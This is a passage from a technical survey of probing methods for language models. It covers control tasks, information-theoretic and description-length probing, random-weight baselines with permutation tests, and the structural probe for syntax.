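where $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Researchers can't compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average loss on new data estimates it and, with enough data, can't be lower, which is why Pimentel and colleagues favour the most accurate probe available.

The more surprising part of the argument concerns what the probe could possibly find. A network computes its activations from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, and processing data can't add information. It can't lose any either if no two sentences produce the same activations, because someone could then, in principle, work back from the activations to the sentence. For BERT this gives

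$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S),$$

so all the quantities are equal. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain sentence does. The assumption is mild, since two sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same long list of numbers. The proof also makes no use of BERT's training, so it applies just as well to a network with random weights that meets the same condition.

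If that is right, nobody needs a probe to find out how much grammatical information a network contains. The usual reason for restricting a probe, that a powerful one might add information of its own, would also be wrong. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a better reason, that a network may make grammatical information easier to extract than it is from raw text. But they found almost no attempts to define ease of extraction, and they point out that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

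Kim and Kim give one justification for a weak probe. Their forecasting networks compute a forecast from the final activations with a linear function, so Kim and Kim count a property as available when a linear probe can extract it. A multilayer probe would be useless for their purpose because it already reaches its best score on the network's input vectors, before any processing. The argument also applies to the last layer of most language models, which feeds a linear function too. It is weaker for earlier layers, because the layers that follow them can compute nonlinear functions.

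Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. In real text *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. Because each word's label is independent of the others, there is nothing to generalise, and the best possible probe is a lookup table that returns the label it saw in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Its accuracy is $1-ue$, where $u$ is the share of test tokens whose word types were not seen in training and $e$ is the error rate of always guessing the most common label. They ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising when learning words is part of knowing a language. As for the mistakes with *-s*, they reply that the multilayer probe is more accurate overall, so a simpler probe will mislead researchers more often.

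Hewitt and Liang intended much of this, since they set out to build a task that only memorising can solve. The objection is strongest when researchers choose a probe for its selectivity, because the most selective probe may just be bad at learning vocabulary. It is weaker when they use the control score only to measure how much a given probe can memorise.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues' alternative keeps the real labels and changes the input. A control function $c$ takes an activation and removes some of what it contains. In their experiments it removes the context, by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word. What the context adds is the gain,

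$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

To estimate it, they train one probe on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, making each as accurate as they can, and subtract the losses. They applied this to a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages, first with ready-made fastText vectors, which are similar for similar words, and then with one-hot vectors, which only identify the word.

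In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Knowing the one-hot vector reduced it to 0.64, the fastText vector to 0.39, and BERT's activation to 0.23. BERT's gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages, by at most 8.8%, in Korean. When the task was to identify the grammatical relation between a word and its head, BERT did better in all 11, by up to 12.2%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a network encodes about context, because most words' tags can be predicted from the word alone.

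In theory, the gain can't be negative, but the estimate was negative in six languages, down to −4.2% in Turkish, because real probes learn from limited data and fall short of the ideal. The two baselines, fastText and one-hot vectors, also show this shortfall. Both identify the word and nothing more, so perfect probes would do equally well on them, but in English they differ by 0.25 bits, which is more than BERT's whole gain over fastText. A probe can guess the tag of an unfamiliar word if its fastText vector resembles those of familiar words, whereas one-hot vectors have no such similarities. The experiment was designed to measure information, but it partly measured how easy that information was to learn from. With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information about the tag that the sentence adds to the word. This is a property of the language and would be the same for every network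 that kept the whole sentence.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction by the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, but only Alice has the tags $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, she would need $-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$ bits for each tag, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. A tag with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a tag with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe and can't train it without the tags, so the message needs extra bits to account for the probe. The total length of the message is the description length.

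In the version called the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, and Alice uses hers to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in batches that roughly double the total each time. Suppose that there are $m$ batches, the first with $n_1$ tags, and let $q_i$ be the probe trained on the first $i$ batches. The total is

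$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{m}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}.$$

If a probe can learn a pattern from a few examples, the later batches of labels take few bits to encode, whereas a list of unrelated facts still takes many bits, even if the probe eventually memorises all of it.

The variational code charges for the probe directly. Its length is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_j\mid x_j)}\right].$$

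Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $w$ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution learned in training. The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, which is the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the tags. Minimising the sum also removes parts of the probe that take more bits to send than they save on the tags, so researchers can see how large a probe each task needs.

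Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using a probe with two hidden layers. In their table, layer 0 is the vector ELMo computes for each word without using its context, and each cell gives the results for real tags and then random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
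| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Without compression, the 950,028 tags in the training set would take about 5.5 bits each, or more than five million bits in total. Using layer 1, real tags take about a sixtieth of that, and random tags take more than five times as many bits as real ones, while accuracy differs by less than six points. The trained probes also differed in size. Both of the probe's hidden layers started with 1,000 values, and at layer 1 they shrank to 55 and 35 for real tags but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

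At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which Voita and Titov treat as a misleading result. But accuracy differs because a word's random label depends only on the word, while the real tag of *back* depends on context that layer 0 doesn't contain. Measured by code length, real tags are still much easier to learn at that layer, as one would expect if similar words tend to share a tag.

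The results also help explain the disagreement over ELMo's layers. Real tags have the shortest code at layer 1, so by this measure parts of speech are easiest to extract there, as accuracy suggested. The code for random tags grows from 470 to 612 kilobits between layers 1 and 2, so the second layer's higher selectivity comes more from the word becoming harder to recover than from any better representation of tags. The small differences in accuracy were also unreliable, since layer 1 beat layer 2 by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed and lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with another.

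Voita and Titov tested probes of different sizes in ten settings. At layer 0, the code for real tags was always shorter than the code for random ones, although the probes were more accurate on random tags in eight of the ten settings. Description length therefore depends less on arbitrary choices than selectivity does. It still depends on the kind of probe, because a pattern shortens the code only if that kind of probe can learn it easily. The experiment did not compare kinds of probe, since all ten settings used multilayer probes.

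### Random labels on a random network

Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe can learn a control task, since the network can't have learned the random labels. If so, the probe's score should be about the same whichever network produces the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) after getting a result that made no sense to them.

They had developed a way of probing GPT-2 without a separate probe. They gave it a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 would answer with the tag. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. They compared this method with a linear probe and a multilayer probe, on both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights.

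| Network and method | Tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2, multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2, linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2, prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2, multilayer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2, linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

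On the random network, prompting learned real tags only slightly better than always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.58% accuracy. That suggests prompting itself contributes very little. Yet it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2. The control scores explain this conflict, because they fell with every method when the network was random, by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the multilayer probe and 13 for the linear probe. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe.

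The result refutes the claim that only the probe matters, but not the reasoning behind random labels. GPT-2 can't have learned the labels, but it can make the identity of each word easier or harder for the probe to use. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers. Training doesn't always move control scores in the same direction. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network gave higher control scores than ELMo, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset everything. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Pythia, control scores hardly changed between the first step of training and the last. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters, but anyone comparing the selectivity of two networks has to check whether their control scores differ.

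### What selectivity still measures

Selectivity is a probe's score on the real labels minus its score on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise. Researchers use it to compare probes on the same network and dataset. It is useful when a researcher suspects that a probe is looking up words, and unnecessary if the design already rules this out. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes probes that predict how often a letter occurs in a word. No word or token in the test set appears in training, so memorising would not help, and a control task would only return chance. The probes still exceed 80% at most layers. Subtracting a control score in such a case can produce meaningless results. Wang and colleagues used separate training and test vocabularies for some numerical properties, which they scored by $R^2$, the share of variation that a probe explains. The control scores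 were negative, and for some properties selectivity rose above 1, the highest value that $R^2$ can take.

Researchers can also test for other shortcuts by assigning random labels according to whatever feature they suspect the probe exploits. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run of the model. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so one control gives all activations at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position can't help to separate successes from failures. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control.

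Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used the original version on seven language models and six languages. They built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages, and reported the selectivity of a probe with 50 hidden values. For named entities, which can span several words, and news topics, which belong to whole articles, they compared the models with random networks instead of using control tasks.

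In isiXhosa, the best layer of XLM-R-large, a model trained on 100 languages, had a selectivity of 38.15. Nguni-XLMR-large, a version adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages, reached 43.13. Both models were tested on the same words and random labels, so the comparison is fair. It supports Aduah and Meyer's conclusion that adapting a model to a language improves what it encodes about that language.

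Comparisons between languages are much less reliable. In Igbo, selectivity ranged from −0.82 to 7.62, and Aduah and Meyer attribute the low values to the small amount of Igbo and related languages in the training data. But AfriBERTa, which had no isiXhosa in its training data, scored 30.87 in isiXhosa, higher than any of the seven models scored in any of the other five languages. The ceiling on control tasks is a more likely explanation for this score than knowledge of isiXhosa. IsiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a test set should contain many word types that never occurred in the probe's training set. Those words lower the control score and so raise selectivity, regardless of what the model has learned.

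## Tests that give the network random weights

Random labels test how much a probe can memorise. To test what the network's training contributes, researchers can keep the real labels and train the same probe on the activations of a copy that has the same architecture but random weights. The probe's score on this copy is called the random-network baseline. The copy has learned nothing from text, so only the trained network's lead over it can be due to training, and that lead is often surprisingly small.

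### How a random layer keeps words apart

Suppose that a layer combines each word with the one before it:

$$h_t = Ux_t + Vx_{t-1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for word $t$, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ contain random numbers. The word vectors can be random too, as long as every *back* gets the same one. In *will back*, the activation for *back* is then the sum of two vectors, one representing "this word is *back*" and the other "the previous word is *will*". Random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular, so a weighted sum that responds strongly to one of them hardly responds to the rest. A linear probe can therefore detect both words and so learn from the treebank that *back* is a verb after *will*.

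Real networks have several layers and nonlinear steps, which distort the information about the input words but don't usually erase it. Engineers have used this for years in reservoir computing, where they leave a network's weights random, train only the function that reads its activations, and use the result for tasks such as speech recognition.

Two papers from 2018 introduced the baseline to the study of language networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs on four tasks, including translation and language modelling, and compared them with LSTMs whose weights and word vectors were all random. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels for what a word combines with. The supertag of a transitive verb, for example, indicates that the verb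 takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence.

The table shows the accuracy of the best layer for the untrained LSTM and for a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent label.

| Label and share of the probe's training data | Lookup | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
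| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% (layers above the word vectors) | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% (layers above the word vectors) | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network trails by only three points on parts of speech and eight on supertags, but with 1% of the data it does worse than the lookup. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with plenty of data can memorise which labels go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation, and every trained network did worse than the untrained ones.

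Some patterns that researchers had attributed to training also appear in untrained networks. Earlier work had found that the first layer of trained translation models predicts parts of speech better than the second. The first layer of the untrained LSTM also does better, scoring 93.7% to the second layer's 90.5%, so the difference may come from the architecture. Architecture can even matter more than training. A left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 84.9% on supertags, slightly below the untrained network, which had the advantage of processing text in both directions.

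Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, used a different baseline, with random layers on top of trained word vectors. They compressed each sentence into one vector and probed it for ten properties. One task was to detect which sentences had a noun or verb replaced, as in *I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful*. Half of the sentences were altered, so chance is 50%, and averaging the word vectors gives 54.2%. An untrained LSTM that kept the largest value of each entry across the sentence reached 73.3%, and the best of its seven trained versions reached 73.6%.

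The random network shows that training had almost nothing to do with the 73.6% score, which could pass for a grasp of meaning if it were compared only with chance. Conneau and colleagues couldn't explain the score. Word order alone shouldn't help, since the replaced word could be anywhere, and they suspected some other bias in the architecture. The score also depended heavily on the design, so each architecture needs its own untrained baseline. An untrained LSTM that kept only its last activation scored 51.1%, and an untrained convolutional network, which combines short stretches of words, scored 61.4%.

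### Neighbouring words in trained networks

Trained networks also encode the words around each token, so a probe could use the same shortcut on them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how well a small probe could predict a token's neighbouring words from the token's activation. The probe had 43,124 training examples and chose among 8,282 word types.

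| Word to recover | BERT, word vectors only | BERT, best layer | ELMo, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | about 12% or less | 62.3% | 43.7% |
| Previous word | about 12% or less | 51.2% | 43.9% |
| Two words away | about 12% or less | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| Three words away | about 6% | 14.7% | 12.8% |

These figures probably understate what a probe can use, because a near miss such as *backed* for *back* counts as an error but would often still lead to the right label. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that no existing baseline allows this.

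Their hypothesis offers another explanation for the finding, reported in several studies, that probes do best at parts of speech in low layers and at sentence structure in middle ones. That pattern had suggested that the network analyses language in the same order as linguists' software. But a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from BERT's layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away are easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6. Tagging parts of speech mostly requires the immediate neighbours, while parsing relies more on the words further away, so the same order would appear even if all the grammatical analysis happened in the probes.

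Zhang and Bowman drew the opposite conclusion from their own experiment. Their trained networks did better than random ones at predicting labels but worse at identifying neighbouring words, so they reasoned that the advantage on labels must come from something else. That is a good argument against the hypothesis as stated, at least for LSTMs. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained network might store the context in a more useful form than a random one does, without representing grammar. This is possible, but it concedes part of the point. If an activation records that the previous word was *will* or a similar word, such as *may* or *must*, the network has already sorted words into something like a grammatical class.

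The two papers also seem to disagree about small training sets because they use different baselines. Zhang and Bowman found that an untrained network did worse relative to a trained one when the probe had less data. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that with up to 1,024 examples, a probe for dependency relations did better on BERT's plain word vectors than on its best layer. Those word vectors are trained and already group similar words, which helps most when examples are scarce.

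Even the length of the vectors can affect how well a probe performs. ELMo's word vectors are half as long as the vectors from its layers. When Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated each word vector to match that length, a probe on the word vectors beat one on layer 1 with up to 2,048 examples. A random copy of the network avoids this problem because its activations have the same length as the trained ones.

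### The dead salmon

In a well-known example from brain imaging, a method found structure where none could exist. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a change in signal while the photographs were shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of $p < 0.001$, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

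At a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight of the 8,064 voxels would pass by chance, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels have similar signals. No voxels remained after a standard correction for the number of tests. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

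*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In its first example, a BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the activations correlated with the review's sentiment ($p < 0.05$), and a simple probe predicted that sentiment better than chance.

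According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. It wouldn't help with the harder cases, in which a probe scores far above chance on both random and trained networks. The salmon's signal was noise, but a random network's activations carry information about the sentence, so it is a mistake to credit the probe's success to training.

### A test against many random networks

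One random copy may score unusually high or low, so the paper proposes making many. Researchers reset the network's weights $B$ times, train and score a probe each time, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B+1}.$$

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same pool as the $B$ random networks. It would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks, so it would come first by chance one time in $B+1$.

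With $B=20$, a trained network that beats all 20 random ones gets $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single random network matches it, $p$ rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$ and the result is no longer significant. With $B=100$, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.0099, and the result is still significant if four random networks match or beat the trained one, since $p = 5/101 \approx 0.0495$.

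Without the added 1s, a trained network that beat all 20 random ones would get $p=0$, which would mean that chance could never produce such a result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages make this mistake, which understates the true p-value by about one divided by the number of draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the correction for tests that shuffle data, where it means counting the observed case as one of the draws.

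Testing every layer raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. BERT's base version has 12 layers, and the simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0042. No p-value with $B=100$ can be that low, and reaching it would take at least 239 random networks. Researchers can use fewer if they compare the trained network's best score across layers with each random network's best score across layers. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough.

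A small $p$ also doesn't show how large the improvement is. To measure that, the paper reports effect sizes, which give the trained network's lead in standard deviations of the random scores. A small improvement can still produce a large effect size, because random copies of a large network can score almost alike. If their $R^2$ had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would be an effect of 25 standard deviations.

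### Three experiments

The paper applies the test to sentiment, parts of speech and geography, with 100 random networks for each. It uses ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into tenths, trains on nine and tests on the other, and repeats this until each tenth has been tested once.

To test for sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on the averages to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer was it significantly more accurate than probes trained on the random networks. This is probably because an average of random word vectors still records which words occurred, and words such as *awful* reveal the sentiment. BERT's lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, so training may have added something that this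 experiment was too small to confirm.

The part-of-speech test used one linear probe per layer, trained on 500 sentences of news text. All of BERT's layers did much better than always guessing the most common tag, but only the middle layers did significantly better than networks with random weights, and by a much smaller margin.

The geography experiment used data from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). That paper trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produced in Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the much smaller Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept Pythia's trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them.

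The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so nearly half of the variation in location was predictable before the network had combined any words. With random layers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers were better by about 25 standard deviations.

The comparison with random layers doesn't by itself establish the paper's conclusion that the model eventually encodes space beyond what is already in its word vectors. Random layers lose some of the information in the word vectors, scoring 0.38 where the word vectors score 0.45. A trained network that passed the word vectors along unchanged would therefore also beat the random layers. The trained layers would have to score above 0.45 to show that they add geographical information.

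### Choosing a null model

Random networks are one kind of null model, a system known to lack the structure in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, and a result can be stronger than what one null model produces but no stronger than what another does.

| Null model | What it leaves intact | What a higher score than the null shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and tokenizer | Training made the property easier to predict |
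| Random layers, trained word vectors | Also what the word vectors learned | The trained layers do better than random mixing |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | The learned weights in that block help |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on individual entries |
| Shuffled labels | The network and the label frequencies | The activations and labels are related |
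| Early checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later training added something |

Resetting all the weights is the broadest test. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, describes it as showing whether training adds anything "beyond the architecture, the tokenizer, and a fitted readout". *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used it to check a method of searching for meaningful features in individual entries of the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained versions of three recent models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and the random versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The gap is large, but the paper used only one random copy of each model, so the formula above gives each of the three a $p$ of at least one half.

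The baseline also varies widely between experiments. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM reached 93.8% on parts of speech, but a multilayer probe on Li, Cotterell and Sachan's random GPT-2 reached only 47.9%. Both groups had reset every weight, so the difference must come from the architecture, the initial weights or the probe's training. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline with their own network and probe instead of taking it from an earlier paper.

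Keeping the trained word vectors makes the test narrower and usually harder to pass. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept them and scored within a point of ELMo. This test is the right choice for claims about what the layers compute, but it can't detect anything that training put into the word vectors.

Rotation is useless as a null for most linear probes. If researchers multiply every activation by the same rotation matrix $Q$, the probe can rotate its weights to match:

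$$(Qw)^\top(Qh) = w^\top Q^\top Q h = w^\top h.$$

The predictions stay the same, even with the usual penalty on large weights, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Every rotated copy therefore scores the same as the original, so $p$ is always 1. Rotation makes sense when the claim is about single entries, such as a claim that one neuron responds to verbs, because it scrambles the entries and preserves everything else.

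Shuffled labels are the weakest of these tests. Shuffling completely breaks the link between words and labels, whereas a control task gives each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that scores higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones has found some relationship between activations and labels, but a probe on a network with random weights finds one too.

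Checkpoints saved during training show when a property appeared. Conneau and colleagues probed a translation network after each round of training. Accuracy on sentence length fell, while accuracy on the altered sentences stayed flat from the start, which supports their suspicion about the architecture. Even a property that training created may not matter to the finished network. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons that respond to a single class of output. Later work found that these neurons, which once seemed promising for interpreting networks, harm performance and are left over from early training. A comparison with random weights alone would not have revealed this.

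### When the trained network doesn't win

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions against reading too much into a failed test. Probes on the layers of BERT that didn't beat the random networks at parts of speech were still accurate, so those layers contain the information. Much of it was available from the words themselves and would survive passing through layers with random weights. The test shows only that training did not demonstrably make the information easier to extract.

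A null can also be impossible to beat. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a search for directions in activation space that represent moral concepts. The null consisted of random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as the activations. In a Qwen model, the 95th percentile of similarity between these random directions was 0.995, where 1 means identical, so no real pair of directions could stand out. The paper proposes rescaling every entry of the activations to the same spread before drawing the random directions.

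How much a trained network could gain depends on the room above the baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against a floor, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from the whole input:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg probed a network that had learned to combine the results of several studies, testing whether it represented the studies' combined precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative; the network's representation was no worse. The ceiling on $R^2$ fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it.

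Training raised accuracy on Zhang and Bowman's tags by only 3.1 points, from 93.8% to 96.9%, but that was nearly all the improvement possible if human accuracy of about 97% is a fair ceiling. A small lead over a random network can therefore mean either that training contributed little or that the task left little room for improvement. Supertags are a better test because they leave more room.

Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models. The studies covered places, positions in the board game Othello, the truth of statements, and users' demographic groups. This time the baseline was what a probe could predict from the wording of the input. Some of the original claims held up against this baseline, but in other cases the wording accounted for most of the result.

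## Tests that change the words while keeping the grammar

A trained network can beat a random one at predicting parse trees without representing any grammar, because the meanings of words often suggest which ones are linked. Anyone who knows what chefs do with soup can link *chef* and *soup* to *cooked* without looking at the word order. If activations record what words mean, a probe trained on ordinary sentences could use meaning in the same way. Researchers can test for this by changing the words of a sentence while keeping its parse tree. Most of these tests concern the structural probe, which turns activations into dependency trees.

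### How the structural probe builds a tree

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) examines whether distances between activations reflect distances in the parse tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, regardless of the links' direction. A blog post about the probe, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. In the tree, *chef* is one link from *was*, while *store*, the word immediately before *was*, is four links from it.

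The probe consists of a matrix $B$, which multiplies every activation. Its prediction for words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these predictions close to the tree distances $d_T$ in a treebank,

$$\min_B \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|,$$

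where $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by $n^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

Take *dogs chase black cats*, in which *dogs* and *cats* depend on *chase*, and *black* depends on *cats*. Suppose $B$ moves the four words, in order, to the points (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,1) and (1,1,0). Each link in the tree then has a direction of its own, perpendicular to the others, and by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two words is exactly the number of links between them. A real probe gets only roughly this close:

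| Pair | Links apart | Plausible predictions | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs – chase | 1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| dogs – black | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| dogs – cats | 2 | 2.2 | 6 |
| chase – black | 2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| chase – cats | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| black – cats | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

To turn the distances into a tree, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest, linking each pair unless the link would close a loop. The plausible predictions give the correct tree, with the links *black–cats*, *dogs–chase* and *chase–cats*. The random numbers also give a tree, with the links *black–cats*, *dogs–black* and *chase–cats*, two of which are correct.

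This procedure produces a tree from any set of distances, so the tree shape of its output is structure by construction. Unlike the parser that cuts a sentence at its highest-scoring word, it is not biased toward one branching direction. With random distances, every pair of words is equally likely to be linked. A tree has $n-1$ links and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected share of correct links is $2/n$, which is half for a four-word sentence and a tenth for a twenty-word sentence.

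### The original results and their baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, converted to dependency trees. They measured the share of correct links, known as the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. A second probe predicted each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of $Bh$. The word with the smallest predicted depth counts as the root.

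| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correlation with tree distance | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network reading those vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
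| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Nearly half of the links in English join neighbouring words, so a chain that links each word to the next, whatever the words are, gets 48.9% of the links right. The untrained network does better, although Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with a few simple departures. ELMo's trained layer scores 17 points higher than the untrained network. Training appears to contribute less when measured by the correlation, where the untrained network already achieves 60% of ELMo's gain over the chain, compared with 39% for correct links.

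ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries, but giving the matrix $B$ more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain. Hewitt and Manning concluded that both networks embed whole parse trees in a small part of their activation space. The correlation is the more direct evidence for this claim because they computed it before the minimum spanning tree step, which produces a tree whatever the activations contain.

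Ignoring the direction of links makes the results depend less on the choice of formalism but doesn't remove that dependence. The two analyses of *Janet will back the bill* in the first section give most words different heads but share three of their four undirected links.

### The same matrix, trained as a parser

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked what the unusual training target contributed. They kept the matrix $B$ and the distance function and changed only the loss. Theirs comes from an ordinary type of dependency parser, the structured perceptron:

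$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{correct tree}} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{\text{all trees}}\;\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}} d_B(w_i,w_j).$$

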